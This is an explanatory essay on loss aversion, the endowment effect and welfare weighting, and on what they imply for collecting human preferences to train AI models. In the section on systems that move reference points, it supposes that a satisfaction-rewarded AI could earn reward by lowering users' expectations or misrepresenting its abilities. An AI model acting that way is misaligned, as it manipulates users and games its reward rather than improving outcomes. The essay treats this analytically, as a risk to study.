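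One can defend the user's choices by arguing that losing a ticket and not getting one are different outcomes, so the choices don't conflict. An owner may have queued for the ticket, received it from a friend or told people about the concert, and so gives up something that a non-owner never had. The owner may also feel entitled to the ticket.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, explain why this defence needs a limit. If every feature of a situation went into the description of the outcomes, each outcome would be available in only one decision. No choice could then contradict another, and choices would offer little guidance. In 1991, the philosopher John Broome proposed limiting these distinctions by treating two outcomes as different only if a person could rationally prefer one to the other. This seems right, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because the two sides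 disagree about whether owning something gives a person a reason to prefer it.

Bernheim and Rangel suggest a more practical test, asking what changes when someone else takes over the decision. A car's colour stays the same whoever chooses it, so it is a feature of the car. A number the chooser has just seen is part of the frame, meaning the conditions under which the choice is made, and should not affect the evaluation. The wording of a question is also part of the frame. Ownership seems to be part of the outcome, because the user loses the ticket whether the user or the assistant sells it. But the test isn't decisive. Bernheim and Rangel count labelling an option as the status quo among the conditions of choosing, and they accept that different analysts will draw the line in different places.

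The mug experiments show that a person's history with an object doesn't fully explain the endowment effect. Students who had just been given a mug at random still priced it at least twice as high as students without one did. The claim that owners and choosers faced the same outcomes is close to true in these experiments. It is less plausible for a ticket that someone bought months ago and has planned a weekend around.

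### Whether losses hurt as much as people expect

A simpler objection to the claim that welfare depends only on final outcomes is that losing things hurts. Ben correctly predicts that it will, so he makes no mistake in refusing $60. Whether most owners are like him is partly a factual question.

In a 2006 gambling study by Deborah Kermer and three colleagues, people predicted that losses would affect their feelings more than equal gains would. When they gambled, the losses affected them less than they had predicted. They had expected to dwell on a loss more, and to explain it away less readily, than they did. If ticket owners make the same error, many of them are like Ana.

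In *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, Reck and Seibold (2023) contrast this finding with later ones. In 2009 Peter Sokol-Hessner and colleagues measured how much people sweated when they won and lost money. People who were more loss averse sweated more in response to losses relative to gains. Both this difference and their loss aversion shrank when the researchers told them to think like a trader and treat each gamble as one of many. In 2010 Benedetto De Martino and colleagues found no loss aversion in two people with damage to the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear. Reck and Seibold take such evidence to suggest that the pain of losing is real.

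These results are compatible with Kermer's. A loss can produce a sharp reaction when it happens and still matter little by the evening. In that case the owner's reluctance deserves some weight, but less than the owner gives it when turning down $60, so the normative weight π lies between 0 and 1. That is the most natural reading of the evidence, but the evidence comes from laboratory studies with small sums of money. None of these studies followed people who had sold something they were looking forward to.

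Experienced traders show little endowment effect, but this does not settle whether the effect is a mistake. They may have corrected an error, or they may have stopped feeling losses that used to be painful. Similarly, a new nurse's discomfort at the sight of blood is real, and a nurse who stops minding it has not corrected a false belief. In either case, the reluctance to give things up can fade, so a person who dislikes it in themselves may be able to lose it.

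### Choices that no frame reverses

Even if the argument is sound, it doesn't show which choice is the mistake. Bernheim and Rangel try to assess welfare without settling this. In their terms, a person unambiguously chooses x over y if the person never picks y when x is available, whatever the frame. Under their rule, moving the person from y to x is an improvement. Where the person's choices conflict, the rule does not rank the options.

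Suppose a student would sell a mug for no less than $7.12 but pay no more than $2.87 for one, the median prices for sellers and buyers in one of the mug experiments. Exchanging the mug for $8 would make the student better off and exchanging it for $2 would make the student worse off, but the rule doesn't determine which is true of exchanging it for $5.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that these rankings never form a cycle, so any finite set of options contains at least one that the rule ranks below no other. They also prove that no other rule can rank more pairs of options without sometimes contradicting a person's choice. As the conflicts between frames shrink, their rule approaches the standard economic one. But the conflicts are often large. Selling prices for environmental goods average about six times buying prices, so the rule would be unable to rank the options in many of the decisions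 that governments face.

To get more verdicts, an analyst has to set some choices aside. Bernheim and Rangel would discard those in which the person misunderstood the options, perhaps through inattention, a lapse of memory or a wrong forecast of the consequences. Their example is an American visitor to Britain who looks left, steps into the road and is hit by a car coming from the right. The visitor's choice to step out does not show a preference for being hit. Under this standard, an owner who refuses $60 because they overestimate how much they would regret selling has made a mistake, and the choice they made as a non-owner should stand. An owner who forecasts the regret accurately has not misunderstood anything, so both choices remain and the rule gives no verdict.

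Bernheim and Rangel argue that if the analyst asked the person which of the two choices to trust, the answer would be just another choice, made in a frame of its own. If that answer conflicted with others of the same kind, the analyst would have to ask which of those to trust, and so on without end.

*Revealed-preference analysis with framing effects*, by Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck, starts from the people who choose consistently, and makes stronger assumptions to reach stronger conclusions. Goldin and Reck applied their method to an American company that changed its pension plan. When employees had to opt in, 49.1% joined. When the company enrolled them automatically, 85.9% stayed in. If automatic enrolment never puts off anyone who would have opted in, 49.1% would join either way and 14.1% would stay out either way. These consistent employees make up 63.2% of the total, and 77.7% of them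 prefer to join.

The preferences of the other 36.8% depend on what one assumes about them.

| Assumption about employees who follow the default | Share of them who prefer to join | Share of all employees who prefer to join |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | 49.1% to 85.9% |
| They have the same preferences as consistent employees | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| They match consistent employees of the same age, sex, race and pay | 70.9% | 75.0% |
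| They follow the default because the choice matters little to them | 56.1% | 69.2% |

The groups with more consistent employees were also keener to join, which counts against the assumption that everyone has the same preferences. The method can also fail for consistent employees, because someone who puts today's spending ahead of retirement under both systems will look consistent even if the choice is short-sighted.

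All the single-figure estimates for pensions show a majority in favour of joining. Inferring the preferences of people whose choices change from those of people whose choices don't is riskier for ownership, because the people whose choices change when they own something may be the ones who become attached to their possessions. If so, their attachment is part of what the analyst wants to learn, and the choices of people who never become attached reveal little about it.

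### The inner rational agent

In 2016 Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected to the project of recovering what people would want without their biases. They argued that it treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, whose coherent preferences would appear without the shell. In their view, psychology gives no reason to think such an agent exists.

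They discuss a cafeteria customer who picks whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the display. Even with complete information, unlimited reasoning ability and perfect self-control, this customer might still want the cake more when it was at the front, because wanting something more when it is in view isn't an error of reasoning. Removing every error would then leave the customer's preferences as dependent on the display as before. The same could be true of an owner who knows all about the concert, calculates perfectly and still minds losing the ticket.

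The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that economists can identify and correct particular errors without supposing that people have a complete set of coherent underlying preferences. To correct the pedestrian in Britain, for example, we need only know where the traffic comes from. Bernheim instead argues that the framework he built with Rangel defines welfare directly in terms of choice and makes no claim about underlying objectives. On that view, choices deserve respect because they are choices, whether or not they express the preferences of an inner agent.

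Neither reply helps much with ownership. Hausman's works when the person has got a fact wrong, but an owner who accurately forecasts regret has made no such mistake. Bernheim's works if the analyst is willing to make no judgment where choices conflict. An analyst who wants to say what the ticket is worth to its owner, apart from the effect of owning it, still needs something like the inner agent's valuation.

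Sugden's alternative, set out in *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004) and later in *The Community of Advantage* (2018), is to consider what options people have instead of how well their preferences are satisfied. He argues that a larger set of options is better for a person because it lets them do whatever they turn out to want, even if that changes with the frame. He proved that competitive markets do well by this standard without assuming that anyone's preferences are coherent.

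One difficulty for Sugden's criterion is that extra options can stop people from choosing at all. Bernheim and Rangel describe a shopper who picks strawberry jam over any other single flavour but takes nothing when offered thirty. Sugden could answer that this is up to the shopper. The more serious limit is that the criterion compares sets of options, not the options within a set. It gives a government a reason to leave decisions to its citizens, but offers much less guidance to someone who has already agreed to decide on another person's behalf.

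### Reck and Seibold's welfare weight

Another approach is to leave the moral question open and calculate how much depends on it. Reck and Seibold (2026), in the published version of their paper, do this for policies that change prices or reference points. A person in their model chooses an amount x of some good, such as leisure, and keeps y in money. The person's choices maximise

u(x) + y + v(x, r),

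where u is the ordinary value of the good, r is the reference point and v is the extra payoff from gains and losses. The person's welfare is

u(x) + y + πv(x, r).

They restrict π to 0 or 1. In the simplest version, v is zero when x is at or above the reference point r, and −Λ(r − x) when x is below it. Λ measures the strength of loss aversion, and Λ = 0 means there is none.

Moving the reference point has two kinds of effect on welfare. The direct effect is the change in felt gains and losses when behaviour stays the same. The behavioural effect comes from people acting differently. For someone who isn't exactly at the reference point, a small increase in r changes welfare by

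πv_r − (1 − π)v_x x_r.

Here v_r is the change in the gain-loss payoff as r rises, v_x is reference dependence's extra pull on the person's choice, and x_r is the change in behaviour. The first term is the direct effect and the second is the behavioural effect.

If felt losses count fully (π = 1), the person was already making the best choice for themselves. A small change in behaviour then makes almost no difference to their welfare, just as a small step at the top of a hill hardly changes one's height, so only the direct effect counts. If felt losses don't count (π = 0), they had been leading the person away from the best choice, so a change in behaviour can help or harm.

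Suppose that, leaving reference points aside, a worker would do best to retire at 66. The government calls 65 the normal retirement age, so every month of work beyond it feels like a loss of leisure, and the worker retires at 65. If the government changes the normal age to 66 and the worker retires then, the worker is better off whether the feeling of loss is a bias or a real preference. If it is a bias, the worker now retires at the right time, and if it is a real preference, the worker can now stay until 66 without suffering a loss.

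Reck and Seibold prove that this agreement holds generally under certain conditions. For any one person, the direct and behavioural effects of moving a reference point never have opposite signs, so π affects the size of the benefit or harm but not its direction. The main condition is that sensitivity does not diminish, which excludes prospect theory's usual curved value function. They defend this assumption by arguing that there is little evidence of diminishing sensitivity in choices without risk, and that it hardly matters near the reference point.

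The welfare effect of a price change, by contrast, depends on π. A higher price costs people money whatever π is. It also changes what they buy, which improves their welfare only if reference dependence had led them to buy too much. There is therefore a case for a corrective tax if π is 0, but not if π is 1.

#### Two pension reforms

Data from the German pension system provide a practical test of both results. Workers learn their "normal" retirement age from official letters, and for people born in 1946 it was 65. These workers were roughly thirty times more likely to retire in the month they reached that age than retirement rates at nearby ages would suggest. Financial incentives don't explain this, because the reward for working longer increased at 65. Reck and Seibold estimate that each month of work beyond the normal age felt as bad as losing 46% of a month's gross wage, on top of the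 ordinary burden of work.

They simulated two reforms that would each delay retirement by 4.5 months on average. One raises the normal retirement age from 65 to 66. The other raises the pension increase for each year of work beyond the normal age from 6% to 10.4%. The effects, in euros per worker, are as follows.

| Effect | Normal age of 66 | Larger reward for late retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Pension system's finances | +6,358 | −1,741 |
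| Worker's lifetime consumption | +4,230 | +12,147 |
| Ordinary burden of extra work | −2,950 | −2,187 |
| **Total if π = 0** | **+7,638** | **+8,219** |
| Felt loss from working longer | −6,835 | −8,743 |
| Relief from the later reference point | +7,946 | 0 |
| **Total if π = 1** | **+8,749** | **−523** |

Raising the normal retirement age is worthwhile whether reference dependence is a bias or a real preference. Workers retire later, which feels like a loss if they still compare themselves with people retiring at 65, but the later reference point more than makes up for it. The larger reward for delaying retirement leaves the reference point at 65 and pays people to move away from it. The reward does a lot of good if their reluctance to move was a bias, but slight overall harm if it was a real preference.

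Reck and Seibold don't consider values of π between 0 and 1, but the totals for those values can be calculated from their figures. Behaviour doesn't depend on π, so the totals lie on a straight line between the two in the table. Raising the normal age then has a positive total at every π, and the larger reward has one until π reaches about 0.94. An official who was unsure about π could therefore support both reforms. The best size for the reward is much more sensitive to π, at 20.4% a year if π is 0 and 7.8% if π is 1.

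The value of raising the normal age depends on what workers are averse to losing. The figures above assume that it is only leisure. If workers also treat the normal age as a benchmark for their income, raising it makes those who retire early feel poorer. Retirement ages give some indication of how common this is, because aversion to losing leisure leads people who would have retired later to retire at 65, while aversion to losing income leads people who would have retired earlier to wait until 65. Reck and Seibold estimate that 13% of the workers clustered at 65 would otherwise have retired earlier. On that estimate, the reform is still worth €7,630 per worker if π is 0, but only €2,713 if π is 1.

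The total would be negative for π = 1 if the share were above 18%, and for π = 0 as well if it were above about 40%. Between those figures, the sign of the total depends on π. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies to one person at a time. A national reform helps some people and harms others, and π affects how much each group's gains and losses count in the total.

Choices alone also cannot rule out the possibility that people behave as they do because they undervalue gains, not because they dread losses. Their behaviour would look the same, but raising the normal age would then reduce welfare. Reck and Seibold reject this explanation because of the psychological and neurological evidence, so even their most robust verdict does not rest on choices alone.

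The total also doesn't show who benefits. In practice, raising the normal retirement age usually means a smaller pension for anyone who retires before it. Including that cut leaves the total gains unchanged, but the average worker loses €2,379 if π is 0 and €1,268 if π is 1, while the pension system gains €10,017. An adviser to the government and an adviser to the average worker would therefore disagree about this reform whatever they thought about loss aversion.

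In the supplemental appendix to the published article, Reck and Seibold explain why they don't treat the reference point as a frame. A frame should not directly affect well-being, but a person in their model would pay to have a different reference point. In earlier work with Goldin, Reck had listed the reference point as a possible frame. The change matters because calling it a frame assumes from the start that π is 0. But to describe welfare when π is 0, Reck and Seibold still need to know how people would choose if reference points had no effect, and they concede that such choices would be hard to observe. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden would doubt that there is always a fact about how people would choose. For retirement, researchers can at least make a reasonable estimate from the ages at which people retire when no official age is nearby.

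### Selling prices and buying prices in public policy

Governments in effect decide whether to count loss aversion whenever they put a price on something that isn't sold in a market. For the duck hunters' marsh, average willingness to pay (WTP) was $247 and average willingness to accept (WTA) was $1,044. If draining the marsh were worth $600 per hunter to a developer, an agency would approve the plan if it used WTP and reject it if it used WTA.

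Traditional welfare economics values a change at the sum of money that would leave people as well off as they were before it. This is the most they would pay for an improvement or the least they would accept for a loss, so the traditional approach uses willingness to accept (WTA) when a project takes something away. Economists had little reason to worry about the difference between the two figures as long as they expected it to be small. Robert Willig showed in 1976 that it is small for ordinary price changes with small income effects.

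Agencies have mostly used WTP even for losses. In 1993 a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow advised the US government on surveys about environmental damage, and recommended WTP as the conservative choice. Under 2003 guidance for federal regulators, either measure could be right, depending on who holds the property rights, but WTP was usually preferred because WTA was hard to estimate. These are reasons to distrust WTA surveys, but they don't show that a person who loses a marsh has lost only what they would have paid to keep it.

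Jack Knetsch, who ran the early swap experiments with mugs and chocolate, argued that agencies which use willingness to pay to value losses undervalue them and so permit too much damage. He also argued that the right measure depends on what people regard as normal, which may differ from the current state. If residents still regard a clean beach as normal after an oil spill, for example, cleaning it reverses a loss rather than providing an improvement, so the agency should ask how much they would accept to go without the clean-up.

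Using WTA for losses and WTP for gains favours whatever people start with. The agency in the example would refuse to drain the marsh for a benefit of $600 per hunter. If the marsh had been drained generations ago and nobody missed it, the same agency would refuse to spend $600 per hunter on restoring it. Bernie O'Brien and colleagues pointed out in 2002 that patients may likewise demand more to give up an existing treatment than they would pay for an equally effective new one. A health service that followed those valuations would keep old treatments that it would not introduce today.

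Whether that is a fault depends on π. If losses really harm people more than equal gains help them, a health service is right to be slower to withdraw a treatment than to decline a new one. To be consistent, it would also have to count a tax increase as a loss to the people who pay it. If loss aversion is a bias, WTA overstates the harm, but WTP may be wrong too, because people may also be too reluctant to part with their money. The choice price would then be the better measure, because the question used to elicit it presents both options as gains. An agency could include that question in the same surveys, but it may be hard to persuade people who regard the marsh as already theirs to answer as if it were not.

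## Changing how preferences are asked for

An agency that surveys hunters can choose which price to ask about, and a developer can choose which questions annotators and users answer. Some changes to a question show how unstable people's answers are, some make the answers more stable, and some only hide the instability.

| Change | Effect on instability | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating items | Measures it | A frame that is the same each time |
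| Rewording items | Measures it | Ownership, and differences in how people read the criteria |
| Balancing owner and non-owner versions | Measures it if the developer records the version, and otherwise hides it | Which version to act on |
| Recording the frame | Measures it | Which frame to act on |
| Offering only gains | Reduces it | Losses that really matter to the person |
| Training annotators | Reduces it or hides it | Views that the training overrode |
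| Allowing "no preference" | Measures it, and reduces forced answers | Why the person has no preference |

### Checks and safeguards

Repeating an item in a later session shows whether an annotator has a settled answer. Ghafouri and colleagues treat inconsistent answers across sessions as a sign of a non-attitude. Because repeating every item would be expensive, they suggest repeating a small subset, though nobody yet knows how small it can be. Developers can't save money by screening annotators in advance, because demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency. A repeat test can also miss an endowment effect, since the ticket's owner would pass it by refusing $60 both times.

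Rewording can catch effects of phrasing if the two versions mean the same thing, but it doesn't catch differences in interpretation. If one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both will look consistent, and their disagreement will look like a difference in values. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend other methods for this problem, such as interviewing annotators about how they understand the criteria.

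A developer can measure the effect of ownership by giving a random half of users the owner's version of a question and comparing the two halves' answers. If the developer doesn't record who saw which version, balancing the questions only hides the effect. In the earlier example, an equal mix of questions put the ticket's value at $60, the same value as a normative weight π of one half would give. Pooling the answers to balanced questions therefore counts half of the owners' extra reluctance as welfare without giving a reason.

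Recording the frame takes little effort by comparison. The record could include who owned what, the exact wording, the order of the options, the starting position of any slider, and whether the annotator wrote the prompt. Lambert notes that researchers have not closely studied how small changes to an interface affect people's answers. As of 2026, no open model comes with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), who analyse RLHF as a kind of survey, read OpenAI's public technical reports and product documentation from 2017 onwards. They concluded that companies disclose too little about RLHF for outsiders to judge how well the resulting systems serve people with different values.

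Asking for a choice price removes the loss from the question, so nobody has to estimate λ and correct for it afterwards. For AI writing, the equivalent is to hide which of two drafts is the user's own. If users recognise their own work, a developer could ask someone else to compare the drafts. Lambert similarly mentions having different people write the prompts and judge the answers as a possible guard against flattery. But an outsider doesn't know what the user would miss, and Ben can't report that selling would hurt if the question involves no loss.

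A "no preference" option lets people with no view say so. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examines votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two AI models. It found that ties were most common between closely matched models, with a median tie rate of 21.1% for the closest pairs. Discarding the ties made differences between models look easier to detect than they were.

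Without an "uncertain" option, people who are unsure may not split evenly among the remaining answers. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) asked language models whether an item was among someone's top choices when ties left the answer open. When the "uncertain" option was removed, almost all the "uncertain" answers became "yes".

A single tie button still doesn't show whether a user is indifferent, finds the options incomparable or is unsure. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) treats these as separate cases. A follow-up offer of $65 for the ticket could help separate indifference from incomparability, since an indifferent user should take it. Developers can also keep ties, because extended versions of DPO can learn from them without the drop in performance that ties cause in standard DPO.

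### Teaching people to fit the algorithm

Researchers usually try to make a model of human choice fit people better. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people fit the model. Their participants compared pairs of short routes taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid. Each move cost a point, each coin earned one, and reaching the destination earned 50. The researchers considered three models of how people might judge a route:

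- **Partial return** is the number of points earned along the route.
- **Regret** is the total amount by which the decisions along the route fell short of the best ones available.
- **Change in expected return** is the points earned, plus the points the vehicle can expect from where it ends up, minus the points it could expect at the start.

Each model puts the difference between two routes' scores into a logistic curve, as the Bradley-Terry model does. Lower regret counts as better.

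Suppose the vehicle is ten moves from its destination, so the most it can earn is 40 points. One route goes three moves in the wrong direction and picks up a coin, earning −2 points. The other goes three moves in the right direction and earns −3. The partial return model predicts that people will prefer the first route 73% of the time. But the first route leaves the vehicle 13 moves away, which lowers the most it can earn in total from 40 points to 35. Its regret is therefore 5, while the second route has no regret. The regret model predicts that people will prefer the first route less than 1% of the time.

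Change in expected return gives the same answer as regret unless luck is involved. If the vehicle takes a bad gamble that pays off, the lucky outcome improves the vehicle's score under change in expected return but not under regret.

The researchers taught everyone the points system first, then tried three interventions. The first displayed each route's partial return or regret beside it, without telling participants to use the number. The second taught participants to calculate one of these quantities and let them practise with feedback. The third changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", and the others saw either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret).

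| Intervention | People per group | Closer fit to partial return | Closer fit to regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not significantly |
| Rewording, in a game with random outcomes | 10 | Not tested | Not significantly |

Showing the quantity worked well, but a developer who could calculate it would already know the reward function. Training is more practical, but training in regret failed to carry over to a new game, perhaps because regret is tiring to calculate. Participants who had learned partial return said they found it easier to stay focused. The control group's answers were also already close to the regret model, which left less room for improvement.

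Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also fitted reward functions to the answers and checked how well a vehicle following those functions would drive. The interventions mostly helped, sometimes even when the shift in people's answers was not significant. The main exception was training in partial return, which made the learned rewards worse when people judged the same game they had trained on. The researchers attribute this to the partial return model, which can leave the correct reward function undetermined.

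Rewording also had an unintended effect. In the game with random outcomes, the researchers asked a third group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage answers based on change in expected return. The new wording did not significantly shift answers towards that model, but it did shift them significantly towards regret. With about ten people per group, these results can't yet show which wording to use, but they are a reason to test a new wording before using it.

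#### Whether training manufactures agreement

People who learn to answer in the way an algorithm assumes may give answers that fit its assumptions and match each other's, whatever they value. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they aim to change how people turn their reward function into answers, not the reward function itself. This distinction is clear in their experiments because they supplied the points system and could compare the learned rewards with it.

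Nobody supplies the true value of a concert ticket. Suppose a developer trains owners to ignore that they own their tickets, and they all start asking $40. A Bradley-Terry model would then fit both owners and choosers. The training would have corrected Ana's answer, but it would have taught Ben to leave out a loss he will feel. The developer could not tell whether the training had changed the owners' answers or their values without knowing whether the reluctance to sell was part of their reward function. The same doubt applies to Plott and Zeiler's mug experiment, where the gap between buying and selling prices disappeared after extensive training.

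Whether it is legitimate to train annotators also depends on what their labels are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' own judgment to new cases, provide evidence about some fact, or have authority to decide how a system should behave. If they are extending the designers' judgment, the designers can reasonably train them and check their work against "gold" labels that the designers wrote. If they have authority, high agreement is no longer a sign of quality, and correcting them towards the designers' answers defeats the purpose of asking them.

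The wording of a question can imply what role the respondent has. Coyne contrasts "Which best fits company policy?" with questions about whether a system should be able to produce a given output. In Coyne's account, a lone annotator has no authority over everyone else, but a representative group might if the developer agrees to be bound by it. The ticket's owner has authority simply because the ticket is theirs. A developer could train annotators to apply a rule against selling tickets without permission, but it would be odd to train the owner in how much to want to go to the concert.

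### Written instructions and past choices

An assistant that works for one person could learn from that person directly instead of from annotators, using either written instructions or a record of past choices. Ellis and Huang (2026) compared the two in *Should I State or Should I Show?* In their online experiment, 267 American adults chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. The researchers gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 a participant's instructions and another copy the participant's 13 choices. Each copy then predicted the participant's choices from 13 new pairs. Real money depended on the results, so participants had a reason to write useful instructions.

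The agent with the past choices was right 74% of the time, compared with 71% for the agent with the written instructions and 65% for an agent that knew nothing about the participant. The three-point difference between the first two is not trivial given that baseline. Two past choices were enough to match the written instructions if they came from the harder questions. The results were similar with GPT-5.4.

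The participants' instructions seem to have been the weak point. When Claude wrote instructions based on a participant's 13 choices, an agent that followed them was right 73% of the time. Claude's instructions were also more than six times as long as the participants'.

The agent given a participant's past choices did better than the one given written instructions for 46% of participants, worse for 28%, and equally well for the rest. Much of its advantage came from people whose choices departed from standard theory, for example by changing their preference when all the chances of winning shrank in proportion. The two agents did about equally well for people whose choices fit the theory. When one agent did better than the other, 56% of participants handed their decisions to the better one, which is not significantly better than chance.

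However, Ellis and Huang measured whether an agent could predict a choice, and a predictable choice can still be a mistake. The new lotteries also closely resembled the old ones, and participants owned none of them in advance. Any effect of the format would therefore appear in both the record and the test, and an agent that copied that effect would score higher. Ellis and Huang accept that the comparison is harder to judge when people's stated and revealed preferences differ, for instance because of impatience or a wish to look good, since it may then be unclear what people really prefer.

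Everyday records mix choices made under many frames. At the company that changed its pension plan, an agent that saw only the records from automatic enrolment would overestimate how many employees would choose to join unprompted. A user's history may include subscriptions that renewed by default and tickets the user kept because nobody made an offer. If the user has refused $60 for five different tickets, the user made all five decisions as an owner and none as a chooser or buyer. An assistant could conclude with some confidence that tickets are worth more than $60 to this user, and then pay $60 for one when the user would have paid only $20.

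Written instructions can give an assistant information about π that no record of choices would reveal. Ana could write, "Don't let me hold on to things just because I own them." But she would have to know this about herself, and her instruction is also an answer given in a particular frame. An assistant that has both her instructions and her choices needs a rule for when they conflict. When the researchers gave the models both, Claude followed the written instructions in 67% of conflicts and GPT-5.4 in 49%, so the choice of model partly determines which source prevails.

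### Language models as annotators

AI feedback is already common, though Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. A developer might expect a language model's labels to be free of the endowment effect because the model owns nothing. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several small open models for the effect. They described an everyday object, such as a plain white mug, and either told the model that it had just received the object and asked for the lowest price it would accept, or told it that it didn't own the object and asked for the most it would pay.

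All the models tested set selling prices below buying prices, the reverse of the usual human pattern. Qwen3-4B's selling price, for example, averaged $5.17 and its buying price $7.89. The usual gap makes people trade too little, but an agent with the reverse pattern would trade too much. If it acted on those average prices, it could buy an object for $7.89, sell it for $5.17 and lose $2.72 each time.

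Tak and colleagues suspected that the models treated selling as getting rid of something unwanted, so they tried a version in which the object was an unexpected gift and someone else asked to buy it. Qwen's selling price was $4.13, slightly above the $3.84 it gave when told that it wanted to get rid of the object, but well below its buying price. Both selling prices were lower than the $5.17 it gave under the original wording, so the new wordings widened the reversed gap. Tak and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may have taught them to name a fair price instead of one that served their own interests. Reversed loss aversion is a less likely cause, since Qwen showed little loss aversion in either direction when offered coin tosses.

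Other tests do not show a simple human pattern either. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) measured 30 biases in 20 models that are now old. On a scale from −1 to 1, where positive scores match the human direction, the average was 0.41 for framing effects and 0.33 for loss aversion. But the average for status quo bias was strongly negative, meaning that the models favoured change. GPT-4o scored only 0.06 for the endowment effect. The review *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) reports that loss aversion varies between models and that models are more susceptible than people to nudges (small changes in how a choice is presented).

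A model's ratings can also depend on which comparisons it can make. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), ten models rated feelings about winning and losing money. When the models could use comparative ratings as reference points, their ratings became almost proportional to the sums. A developer could therefore get differently shaped scales from the same model by asking it to rate outcomes singly or together.

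Replacing annotators with models may therefore exchange one ownership effect for another, and mixing human and model labels could hide both. It is uncertain how far the reversed gap carries over to labelling, because naming one's own price is a different task from judging whether an assistant was right to sell a user's ticket. The strongest current models may also behave differently from the small ones Tak and colleagues tested.

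Developers can easily test whether the prices a model gives depend on ownership. They can give it the owner's and non-owner's versions of thousands of questions in separate conversations, so that neither earlier answers nor fatigue affects the results. A model that gave the same price in both versions would be more consistent than most people, but its developers would still need to ask the owner of a ticket, for example, how much losing it would matter.

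## Systems that can move a person's reference point

An assistant that asks how much losing the ticket would matter may already have influenced the answer. If it put the concert in the user's calendar, the user now plans to spend the evening there. If it mentioned that similar tickets sell for $90, an offer of $60 looks poor. An assistant that acts as well as observes helps to set the reference point it has to discover, through defaults, free trials, forecasts and promises, and then learns from answers that depend on what it did.

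### Satisfaction without improvement

Kőszegi and Rabin's formula scores an outcome partly by how it compares with what the person expected, so it can be used to calculate how much a system could gain by changing that expectation. Suppose the gain-loss weight η is 1, the loss-aversion coefficient λ is 2, and the outcome is worth 40 to the user.

If the user expected 60, the score is 40 + 2 × (40 − 60) = 0.

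If the user expected 30, the score is 40 + (40 − 30) = 50.

A system rewarded for satisfaction therefore gains 50 points by lowering the user's expectation from 60 to 30, without improving the outcome. To gain as much with the expectation still at 60, it would have to raise the outcome from 40 to about 57. If lowering expectations is easier than finding better outcomes, training will favour lowering them, even if no developer intended that.

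The user may feel the bad news itself as a loss. If that loss is weighted in the same way, a fall of 30 in what the user expects counts as a loss of 60 points, which is more than the 50 gained. But a system that collects ratings only after the event never records this loss. If the lower expectation lasts, the gain also recurs with every later outcome, while the user feels the loss from the bad news only once.

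Experiments disagree about whether low expectations raise ratings. Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, told people that a travel-planning chatbot was modelled on, for example, a toddler or a trained professional. A hidden person always wrote the chatbot's replies, without knowing which description the participant had seen. Participants whose description suggested low competence rated the chatbot's usability at 4.02 out of 5, compared with 3.58 for those whose description suggested high competence, and were more willing to keep using it. In a separate study, descriptions suggesting high competence attracted more new users, so a company might do best by promising a lot before people sign up and much less afterwards.

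In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) found instead that people who had read an overstated description of a language model began with a better impression of it than those who had read an understated one. Each of the 162 participants read a web page that described one of six models accurately, overstated its abilities or understated them, and then worked with that model. The gap narrowed over three tasks but did not close. Expectations seem to affect what people notice as well as providing a standard of comparison, and the formula covers only the comparison.

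The change in people's impressions depended on whether the model had met their expectations, and was unrelated to the quality of the work they produced with it. In this experiment, a system rewarded for its final rating would have done better by overselling itself, and one rewarded for improvement in its rating would have done better by underselling itself, so part of the reward would have come from the web page in both cases.

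### Trials, defaults and forecasts

Ownership can also raise a measured preference. For example, a subscription might have the same prices as the ticket and be worth $40 a month as a pure gain to a user whose λ is 2. Before trying it, the user would pay at most $20. After a free month, the user thinks of the service as theirs. Cancelling now feels like a loss of 80, and paying p dollars feels like a loss of 2p, so the user will pay up to $40. If the company took card details at the start and the user has come to expect the charge, paying may no longer feel like a loss. If so, the limit rises to $80, the selling price. The user's enjoyment of the service hasn't changed, but a learner trained only on renewals would infer a much stronger preference than one trained only on first purchases.

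Part of such a rise has an innocent explanation, since a month's use also teaches people what a service is like. A developer could separate this learning from the feeling of ownership by letting some trials lapse and asking those users a few months later what they would pay. What they had learned should mostly remain, while the feeling of ownership should fade. Expecting to keep the service may have little effect on its own, as in Heffetz and List's mug experiments.

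Defaults influence choices in conversation much as they do on paper. In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) had a chatbot present hypothetical decisions to 1,100 people, including how to divide a safety budget between cars and roads. When the chatbot described an even split as the current policy, 14% of people chose a 60/40 split. This rose to 23% when it described neither split as current, and to 51% when it described 60/40 as current. For a choice between two academic jobs, describing one as the person's present job raised the share of people choosing it from 53% to 70%.

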